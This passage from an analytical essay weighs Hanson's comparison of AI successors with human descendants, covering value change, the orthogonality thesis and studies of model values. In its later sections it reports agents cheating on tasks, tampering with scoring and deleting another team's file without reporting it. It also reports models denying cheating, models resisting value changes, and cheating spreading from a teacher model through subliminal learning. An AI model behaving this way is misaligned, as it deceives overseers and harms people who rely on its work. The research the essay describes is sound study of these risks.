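| Industry | 15 years | 4 | 60 years |
| Possible next era | 3 months | 240 | 1 year |

If value change tracks doublings, a farmer would have seen almost none in a lifetime. People in the next era would see as much in one year as an adult now sees in sixty, and the changes the World Values Survey recorded over four decades would take eight months.

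Nobody would see 240 doublings, which would multiply the economy by about 10⁷². Hanson's reasoning suggests far fewer. He expects any new era to begin within a century or so, assuming that each era contains a roughly similar number of doublings. By his figures, foragers had about ten and farmers about five. Ten doublings at three months each would take two and a half years, but would still amount to two and a half modern lifetimes' worth of growth.

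But history gives some reason to doubt that value change tracks economic doublings. At Hanson's farming rate, the economy doubled only once between the years 1 and 1000, and in that time most of Europe abandoned its old gods for Christianity. If values kept pace with doublings, an adult today should live through about four times as much change, which is hard to believe.

Modern data allow a better test. *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn* scores 71 countries on how much their answers to the World Values Survey changed between waves. The scores cover up to 145 questions and count change in any direction, with zero meaning no change. Canada scored 0.004, the United States 0.014, China 0.031 and Egypt 0.075. Values changed more in countries where income per head grew faster. A country whose growth was one standard deviation above average had a score about 0.39 standard deviations above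 average, and the association remained when the researchers changed which other factors they controlled for.

This only partly supports Hanson. An association of that size leaves most of the differences between countries unexplained. Some of the highest scores come from Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia in the 1990s, after communist rule had ended and their economies had shrunk, so political upheaval can evidently change values quickly without growth. Fast-growing countries are also often catching up with richer ones and borrowing their ideas, while a world economy at the frontier would have nobody to borrow from. Countries that were already rich changed more slowly, which fits Hanson's claim if they were also growing more slowly. But that result depends heavily on the earliest interval between waves. The effect was at least modest in size in 87% of the researchers' analyses that included this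 interval, but in only 33% of those that left it out.

It is also unclear whether changes in values cause economic growth or result from it. Ruck and colleagues compared the values of people born in each decade of the twentieth century with their country's income in later decades, and also tested whether income predicted later values. A rise of one standard deviation in secularisation preceded a rise in income per head of about $1,000 after ten years and $5,000 after thirty. Growth did not predict later secularisation. Tolerance predicted growth better than secularisation did, and once they accounted for tolerance, secularisation added almost nothing to the prediction.

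*Cultures and Persons* describes a test by the political scientist Christian Welzel across 49 countries, which found that greater wealth led people to put more weight on personal freedom, and that this emphasis in turn helped economies grow. The test is not decisive, because Welzel had to fill in missing years by extrapolation. *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, which uses data from 495,011 people born between 1900 and 1999, also concludes that economic development and generational replacement drive cultural change. But it attributes roughly half of the variation in national cultures to lasting differences between countries.

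The direction of causation matters for Hanson's forecast. If new values mostly help to cause growth, growth that comes from machines need not change human values at the same rate. Cohort replacement would also lag behind such growth. About a quarter of adults are now replaced during each doubling of the economy, but if the economy doubled every three months, fewer than one in two hundred would be. Human values could keep up only if adults changed their minds far more readily than the surveys suggest they do.

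So a sixtyfold speed-up would most likely make human values change somewhat faster than now, but nowhere near sixty times faster. Artificial minds wouldn't have the same limit, because developers or other AI systems could produce a new generation as often as they liked. The values of humans and their successors could then move apart more quickly than Hanson's picture of a single accelerating civilisation suggests.

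### Does clock time matter?

In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson gives a reply that does not depend on the speed of change. He asks readers to imagine that the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000. Descendants live faster lives, the gaps between generations shrink, and technology and social life speed up to match, so everything that happened to our ancestors happens again in less time. If earlier generations could manage their conflicts with the next, he sees no reason why these faster ones couldn't, as long as neighbouring generations still have comparable power.

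He argues more generally that "soon" means little by itself. It matters that a cancer will kill someone soon only if "soon" means before doctors find a cure, or before the patient has finished raising their children. A cancer that grows ten times faster than expected might not be so bad if everything else goes a hundred times faster. Hanson made a similar point in his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares, where he doubted that he should care about clock time rather than the rate at which the key creatures experience events.

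The principle seems right. If every process in a society ran sixty times faster, including thought, childhood and the courts, nobody inside it would notice. But in the compressed history Hanson describes, everybody speeds up, and people with ordinary biological brains would not. They would still need about eighteen years to grow up, and would read, argue and get used to new ideas at the same rate as now.

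Suppose the economy doubled every three months. During a lawsuit that took a year from filing to judgment, it would grow as much as it now does in sixty years, as if a court today were ruling on a claim from 1966 under laws written for that time. Someone retired for twenty years would need the promises made on the first day to survive eighty doublings, compared with one or two today.

Hanson's test of relative rates supports the critics when applied to humans who stay as they are, because successors change faster than before while these humans adapt no faster. Whether clock time matters then depends on who the key creatures are. It matters little if they are the fast minds, who might soon be the great majority. But Chalmers was asking what would happen to us, and clock time still matters for unchanged humans.

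Hanson anticipates part of this objection. He grants that more generations might be alive at the same time, and answers with a thought experiment. In it, the industrial revolution never happened and the economy still doubles only every thousand years, but people can preserve brains in plastic and revive them much later. A small fraction of each generation goes into storage and is revived over the next thousand generations. Hanson asks whether this would suddenly make conflict between generations unmanageable, so that the present generation had to ensure that no later one ever had the wrong values.

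If a society revived people from the past, its members would probably go on dealing with their own parents and children much as before. The revived people, though, would wake up knowing nothing useful, with no relatives and perhaps with property claims that nobody remembered, so how well they did would depend almost entirely on the goodwill and laws of strangers. They would also be a tiny minority and cheap to look after. Unmodified humans among fast AI successors would be in much the same position, except that they would include everyone who had not sped up, and they would be awake throughout.

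A defender of Hanson might say that humans could hire AI systems to follow events, negotiate and go to court for them, much as people now hire lawyers and fund managers. Courts could also use AI to work faster, and some people might choose to become faster minds. These remedies would help with laws and contracts, but they would do less for the grandmother who wants to understand her grandchildren and perhaps change their minds, since an agent can summarise an argument but can't think it through for her. She would also have to trust an agent whose values she could not easily check.

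Faster change therefore weakens the protection that slow change gives older generations. Beyond some speed, it would probably destroy the part of that protection that relies on people understanding one another, though the part that relies on law might survive if the law sped up too. Biological descendants who thought sixty times faster would cause the same trouble, so the problem doesn't depend on the successors being artificial.

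### How fast AI systems are changing now

New AI models arrive much more often than new human generations. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex two months later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the published test report on Opus 5.5 to about late September. If a new model arrived every six months, a sixty-year adult life would overlap with 120 models but only two or three new human generations. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because many new models are modest revisions of old ones, more like the same person a year later than like a child.

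The pace of improvement has also picked up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

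Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. That is roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

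The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one sudden jump and no general change of pace, though the unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

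A doubling of the rate at one company is far smaller than the sixtyfold change in Hanson's example, which concerns the whole economy. The AI industry's growth looks closer to it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early figures for 2026. At those rates, revenue doubles about every seven, five and four months. But small industries often grow quickly for a while, and the rest of the economy is not doubling every four months.

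These figures show how quickly AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely sold, not how their values are changing. A more capable model could have exactly the same values as the one before it. The human surveys are still relevant because of how models change. Developers normally leave a model's settings fixed after release, so its basic dispositions are even more settled than an adult human's. Change comes almost entirely when a new model replaces the old one, which is cohort replacement at intervals of months.

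Generational replacement keeps human values fairly stable because each cohort stays around for decades. The same process could change the values of AI systems very quickly, or hardly at all, depending on what their makers put into each new model. People still decide which models to release. But if AI systems take over more of the design work, as they seem to be starting to do judging by METR's estimate, people will have less time to examine each generation before it begins work on the next.

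## Could a superintelligent successor want anything at all?

A rapid succession of AI models threatens people only if the models can come to have bad values. Many people who worry about AI think the models could come to have almost any values, because a mind can be extremely intelligent without caring about anything humans care about. If this is true of AI successors but not of children, it may be the most important difference between them.

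### What the orthogonality thesis says

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goals, or values.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that skill to pursue any goal, so a brilliant AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom thinks we find this hard to believe because every mind we know well is human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom allows a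 few exceptions. A very stupid mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits David Hume's view of reason, which Chalmers contrasts with Immanuel Kant's. Hume thought that we use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we want, but that reason alone gives us no goals, so a perfectly rational being could value anything. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant is right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion", and AI++ would presumably be benign. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. Hume's view assumes that goals are separate from reasoning, and Chalmers doubts that this is true of humans or will be true of every AI.

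Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if Hume were wrong and some moral beliefs did motivate whoever holds them. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and an agent's power comes from its skill at planning.

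### Might cleverer minds become better ones?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, defends something closer to the Kantian view, using premises that Bostrom mostly accepts. Suppose a company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The instruction doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips twenty nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world, or clips that nobody is left to use. Petersen argues that programmers could never settle all such questions in advance, so an AI whose goal is at all complex must learn what that goal is.

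It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal, because a learner needs a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and that standard looks like its real final goal. Petersen answers that people often begin with a vague aim and make it more definite by fitting it together with their beliefs and other aims. When Scrooge comes to prefer warm company to money, he seems to have learned something about what is worth wanting. Saying that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it explains very little, because "happiness" is so vague. The standard is therefore coherence, which guides the learner without being a goal itself.

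Petersen next argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. The philosopher Sharon Street describes Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, but knows she will want to cancel when the day comes. She therefore has to plot against her later self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent avoids such conflicts by treating its later self as part of the same plan. Because software can copy and rewrite itself, an AI would find no sharp line between its later self and its descendants. Petersen thinks the same reasoning extends back to the humans who designed the AI, and from them to everyone else. An AI that tried to make its goals cohere with everybody's would be doing something very like ethics.

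The backward step, in which an agent adopts its predecessors' goals, looks weak. An agent has reason to want its successors to share its goals, since they will then work towards them, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Children usually know what their parents hoped for, and many want something else without having reasoned badly. Petersen also concedes that an AI with a simple, exactly specified goal would have nothing to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligence will automatically be ethical at about 30%. The other 70% need not always end in disaster, because people might still make an AI ethical on purpose.

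Convergence would support Hanson's comparison. If good reasoning led every sufficiently intelligent mind to the same values, it would lead our biological descendants to them too, so they and our AI successors would end up wanting much the same things.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it shows AI to be dangerous. The usual argument for the danger has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. They think "intelligence" means something different in each premise. An AI that escapes human control needs general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching the goals one has been given.

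Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to people who fear AI, it would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason about so much besides Go would never notice that some things matter more than winning at it. Humans do sometimes reconsider their goals and act on what they conclude.

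Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the program could consider the idea that something matters more than Go and reject it. Part of being intelligent is not believing false things, and if "matters" means "matters to me", the idea is false for a program that only wants to win at Go. An AI that wants paperclips might also wonder whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would judge the change by its current goal, and changing would usually mean fewer paperclips. In one odd exception, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

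Häggström thinks morality could change such a mind only if three controversial claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and an agent that discovers them will act on them. He is sceptical, but doesn't rule the combination out. He also admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Even a moral AI might not be safe for humans. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's later work in which the morally right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that followed this morality might turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

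Häggström seems right that an agent can reflect on a goal without changing it. The charge of ambiguity is also much weaker if we drop the word "intelligence". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) had already proposed "optimization power" instead, meaning the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. A machine with enough optimization power could defeat human attempts to control it without being wise in any ordinary sense.

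But Häggström's reasoning fits an agent with one clear final goal better than it fits the agents we know. Bostrom suggests that humans let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. An AI that gets its dispositions from training might not know its values exactly either, and reflection might then change it a good deal, for better or worse. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out a middle possibility, in which reflecting minds settle on one of a limited number of sets of values, depending on where they start. AI systems might start much further apart than human children do, or further from us.

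### Possible, likely, and likelier than in our descendants

Discussions of orthogonality often run together three claims:

1. Minds with almost any goals are possible.
2. A particular way of building AI is likely to produce goals that are bad for humans.
3. Such goals are likelier in AI successors than in human descendants.

We can show that AI successors differ from children only by comparing them with human descendants. Suppose AI successors had a 5% chance of having terrible values and human descendants had a 1% chance. Both chances would be low, but AI successors would still be five times as likely to have terrible values. If the chance were 60% for both, we should be very worried, but their values would give us no reason to prefer either kind of successor.

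The orthogonality thesis supports only the claim that a superintelligence could in principle want almost anything. Bostrom notes that this doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give one an arbitrary goal. The thesis also covers every possible agent, including biological ones, so with enough genetic engineering, somebody might in principle produce a human descendant whose main goal was to count grains of sand.

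*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest thesis about possibility but then rely on a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom keeps the two apart fairly well, but he adds that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. That claim needs separate support. Petersen's questions about paperclips suggest that apparently simple goals are also hard to specify, and developers who train large neural networks don't directly write in either kind of goal.

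### Ice cream and sucralose

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares try to show that a superintelligence with strange goals is likely, not just possible. They begin with natural selection, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweet, fatty and salty food because it helped them survive and leave descendants. People now eat ice cream, sweeten drinks with sucralose, which tastes like sugar but provides no energy, and have sex with contraception. Someone who understood selection very well might have predicted that humans would like fat, sugar and salt, but that prediction fits bear fat with honey and salt flakes at least as well as it fits ice cream.

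Yudkowsky and Soares think training will go the same way. Developers reward good behaviour, and the AI ends up with whatever wants happened to produce that behaviour in training. When it has more power and more options, those wants may lead it to something nobody intended. In passages Hanson quotes, they say that companies will get AI systems that want "weird and surprising stuff", and that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict. They also think a future full of flourishing people would rarely be the most efficient way to satisfy such preferences.

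Uncertainty about what a mind will want doesn't show that it will want something terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly that very few possible wants include happy, free people. That would be decisive if training picked wants at random, but developers repeatedly correct or discard systems that behave badly. A better reason for concern is that a want can match human welfare in training and diverge from it later, just as sweetness was a good sign of nourishment before people made sweeteners such as sucralose. Our taste for sweetness evolved without any exposure to sucralose, whereas developers can test a system in many unusual situations. But they can hardly test how it would behave with the power to do whatever it liked, because they would have to either give it that power or completely convince it that it had it.

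In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope criticises an earlier version of the evolutionary analogy. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them want it directly, whereas AI systems encounter human values directly during training. This makes a better result possible, but a system can still understand a value without sharing it, just as Häggström's Go player could know the Ten Commandments by heart and care only about Go.

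### Does the argument condemn all descendants?

Hanson objects that Yudkowsky and Soares' reasoning proves too much. Suppose we divide any future creatures that selection or training has changed into a small "us" and a big "them". We can't predict what they will want, and they will be much stronger than us, so by the same reasoning they will kill us and we must prevent them from existing. The argument doesn't depend on their being machines, so it would also apply to our great-grandchildren, and few people would accept that conclusion.

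A more promising reply than those based on speed or pliability is that we know far more about what our great-grandchildren will want than about what an AI successor will want. We predict children's desires by looking at their parents, not by reasoning from natural selection. The ice cream example shows that people's desires differ from what selection favoured, but not that they differ from their ancestors' desires. A forager who loved honey would probably have enjoyed ice cream the first time they tasted it.

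Developers training an AI are in the position that natural selection was in with human foragers. They reward some behaviour and hope that the right wants lie behind it. Parents face less of this problem, because a shared nature already gives a child most of the basic wants the parents care about. This supports the claim that, at least for the next few generations, very strange wants are more likely in a mind produced by training than in a human child, though we can't tell from this argument how much more likely.

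The ice cream example gives us less reason to fear emulations, which would probably start with human values. Hanson's objection is also stronger for remote human descendants. People's wants after thousands of generations of selection in new surroundings, or after extensive redesign of the brain, would be hard to predict from their distant ancestors. Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to worry about biological descendants too.

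They could probably accept this. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, they write that locking civilisation into the values of 21st-century humans would be dystopian. They want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and hope for a future with many strange kinds of mind. But they oppose handing power to a superintelligence before people understand how to make one that cares about other minds. Hanson is therefore wrong if he means they must reject every changed descendant, but right that their reasoning gives no special status to biology.

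A reader of Hanson's post defends their position by analogy with engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a good engine, and random changes will ruin a working one, but knowledgeable engineers can change the design without ruining it. This is a fair answer to anyone who trusts undirected change. AI developers fall somewhere between random tinkerers and these engineers, since they steer towards behaviour they want but don't have a design they fully understand.

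Hanson also doubts that a mind's training tells us nothing about what it will later want. Falk Lieder, a commenter on a forum copy of Hanson's post, thinks that even the human taste for ice cream was predictable. An agent with limited resources needs to detect when it has achieved an important subgoal, such as finding food. Its detectors can check only a few features, with limited precision, and evolution or training will tune them to the distinctions that mattered at the time. Our ancestors never met sucralose, so a tongue that responded to sweetness was good enough. We should expect new things that closely resemble the old target to fool the detector. Lieder suggests that developers could predict similar failures in AI and prevent them, reduce the damage, or keep the systems away from situations where such failures are likely.

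Erich Grunewald replied that Lieder's account works for simple cases but not for peacocks' tails, or for important parts of human life such as poetry, chess, comedy and monasticism. Nobody could have deduced these from natural selection. We may be able to predict from Lieder's account that training will go wrong somewhere, but not where, and Grunewald doubts that this would help developers much. He seems right about the details. Knowing that detectors are imprecise is useful if we also know what they detect, but in an AI that is often what we are trying to find out.

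Older people can live safely among the young without foreseeing their interest in chess or poetry. They mainly need the young to go on caring about other people, which is easier to predict in children than their hobbies. We could likewise live with an AI successor whose interests baffled us, provided we could predict how it would treat us. Hanson suggests we needn't get even this right at the start, because there might be a long period in which people respond to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like. That would help if bad wants showed up in behaviour while people could still correct them. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system to seem obedient while it is weak and to act on its other wants only once it has the power to do so.

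## Do AI systems inherit human values from human culture?

Developers make today's leading AI systems largely out of human writing and then train them to do human work, so they are not picking minds at random from all those the orthogonality thesis allows. Hanson thinks this makes the systems our heirs in much the same way that children are. If he is right, human culture might give AI successors enough of our values to make living with them tolerable, as a shared biological nature does for children.

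### Hanson's mind children

Hanson's Quillette essay takes the phrase "mind children" from the AI researchers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. Its argument is roughly this:

1. A creature's "genes", in a broad sense, are whatever parts of it shape its own behaviour and that of its descendants.
2. DNA carried most of them for billions of years, but in humans culture has carried the larger share for ten thousand years or more.
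3. People want AI systems that can share their world, so they give them tendencies to express and value human things such as laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty.
4. AI systems that help to build new ones will tend to pass these tendencies on.
5. So AI systems carry our genes, in the broad sense, and are our descendants.

Hanson adds that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, however strange, so hostility to AI is an evolutionary mistake. This adds little to his argument, because contraception is an evolutionary mistake too, and few people think that counts against it. The argument matters for its predictions about AI systems, whether or not natural selection would favour them.

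Culture probably explains most of the difference between us and people ten thousand years ago. But the second premise is harder to assess than it looks, because a comparison over time, like a twin study, can't detect what everyone inherits through DNA.

The third premise confuses knowing about a value with having it. In Lantz's paraphrase of their conversation, Hanson told Grace that ChatGPT does care about Star Trek versus Star Wars, because we made it care. Grace said it could briefly pretend to care. Hanson replied that its descendants really would care, and would continue human quarrels, such as Plato versus Aristotle, forever. That may be true, but a system trained on everything people have written has been trained on both sides of every quarrel, as well as on confessions, swindles and incitements to murder. Human culture contains cruelty as well as kindness, and something has to determine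 which of them a learner adopts.

Hanson thinks the market will do much to give AI systems human values. Customers will buy systems that behave like decent colleagues, so developers will make them. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to Hanson's charge that people who worry about AI are "othering" it, or fearing it because it is unfamiliar. Carlsmith takes the charge seriously but points out that some differences justify fear. You are right, for example, to keep your babies away from someone who likes to murder people. The charge therefore succeeds only if AI systems are no more dangerous than future humans. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AI will have values like ours because it will be trained to fit into the human economy.

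Until the auditors stop coming, an employer who looks only at the accounts can't tell a bookkeeper who is honest by conviction from one who is afraid of the auditors. Hanson could fairly say that employers have never been able to see anyone's motives and that the economy works anyway. But we know a good deal about even the frightened bookkeeper because we share a human nature with him. He probably loves somebody, and would be upset if a colleague collapsed at the next desk. With an AI system, we have to measure whether it has traits like these.

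### Do language models have preferences of their own?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known attempt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they assumed that each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and that the chance of choosing x over y is

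P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a number. If both outcomes have a spread of 1 and x has an average value 1 higher, a model should choose x about 76% of the time.

A set of values predicted models' choices better as the models got larger, whereas no set of values would predict arbitrary choices well. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and then z to x less than 1% of the time. Models from different developers also became more alike in their values as they grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because they learn from overlapping text. Hanson's argument would lead us to expect this.

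Some of the values the team found are less welcome. GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The team calculated the exchange rate between lives by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the value the model placed on N lives from each country, then finding the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same value. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, though most of them were strongly averse to gaining power by force.

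Two studies from 2026 suggest that the models' preferences are less settled than they sound here. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models kept their broad priorities, but the median change in their exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. The logarithm in the curve helps explain these swings, because it means that a small change in how much a model seems to value something produces a large change in the number of lives. A model writing a Reddit post might also be choosing what suits the post, as a ghostwriter would. If so, it is hard to tell when, if ever, its choices show what the model itself prefers.

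The other study, *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model would rather save a small forest than a museum, for example, it should also prefer saving a large forest to saving the museum. The study took 100 of the earlier outcomes, made seven versions of each from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. On average, a model's preference rose from version to version without a dip in only 59.5% of cases. The best result was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with time to reason. The test is severe, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as failure, and preferences usually trended in the right direction. People might not do much better. But larger models were not consistently more coherent. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored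 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%.

The models were most consistent about the survival of people and other species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing the disagreements in their training text. If so, Hanson was right that AI systems would inherit our disagreements, but they don't inherit them as children do. A child who grows up among people arguing about religion usually ends up on one side, or at least with a reason for staying out of it, whereas the models give inconsistent answers.

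### How the models compare with people

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on Schwartz's ten basic values. They asked each model 150,000 questions and treated its answers as a spread of opinion, like those of a country's population. On their measure, the two most different countries were 0.484 apart. Most of the models were further than that from even the nearest country, and they clustered tightly together. Many came closest to a human type that highly values stimulation, power and self-direction, and only about a tenth of the respondents were of that type.

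So the models seem to have learned from human culture without matching any particular culture's values. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers deliberately training models to be stable and controllable. Part of the gap between models and people may come from the method, since people answered an interviewer once, while the models answered across 625 designed scenarios. Values outside the human range also need not be bad, since an unusually kind person would be far from any country's average too.

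We would learn more from how the models behave when they have something to gain. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and overstepping a boundary to reach the goal. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a very large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

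OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These models presumably learned from much the same human writing, so this shared material can't have determined how honestly they work. Rates also varied widely among Google's own models. Two newer ones, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute count against the alternative explanation that cleverer models cheat more because they find more ways to, or less because they have less need to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect that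 developers' training techniques are the cause. When a user challenged the models, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time.

Siblings can also differ widely in honesty, so a wide range among AI systems doesn't by itself make them unlike children. The low scores are also good news, because they show that a developer can produce a model that hardly ever cheats on tasks like these. But they suggest that this behavior comes mainly from the later stages of training, and only indirectly from the culture the model first learned from.

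### How easily later training changes a model

If later training can make a model honest, it can presumably also make it less honest. Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a special purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can lead it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

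*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three models gave misaligned answers after each was fine-tuned on bad advice in one subject. Each model answered 168 questions outside its subject, eight times per question. The rates were 26.8% for the medicine model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sport model.

Other researchers have since narrowed the claim. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in two well-known families of models, insecure code has this effect only on versions specialised for programming. A low rate of misaligned answers may also mean very little. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this kind of research, describes models that learned peculiar but harmless tastes. They gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time when the tastes were aesthetic and 4.5%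 when they were scatological. An earlier study of deliberately bad code had found a rate of 4.0%. Almost any unusual training could therefore produce a rate of a few per cent, though this can hardly explain rates near 30%.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior can go wrong in quite different ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward, so some of the tendency must already have been there.

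Emergent misalignment may itself come from human culture. Ajayi and colleagues describe a common theory that a language model learns to play a vast number of characters from the text it reads. In human writing, somebody who cheerfully recommends a dangerous drug dose is probably not a nice person in other ways, so a model trained to give such advice could be picking up the whole character. If that is right, emergent misalignment doesn't show that cultural inheritance has failed. The model would have inherited villains along with all the other characters, and a little training would be enough to make it act like one.

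People can also become worse after joining a bad group. But a nurse who learns an incorrect dose from a faulty textbook doesn't usually become spiteful in the rest of her life. She keeps her attachments and still dislikes seeing people suffer, because those feelings didn't come from the textbook.

### What models pass on to other models

Hanson's argument also requires AI systems to pass our values on to the systems they build. Developers already train many models on text that other models wrote, which provides some evidence about what gets passed on.

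A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers came to prefer owls. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more worrying traits could spread the same way. They altered a teacher so that it cheated in a chess game that nobody could win honestly, then trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences, in which a human reader would have seen nothing wrong. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before this training and at most 7.3% for students of ordinary or randomly altered teachers.

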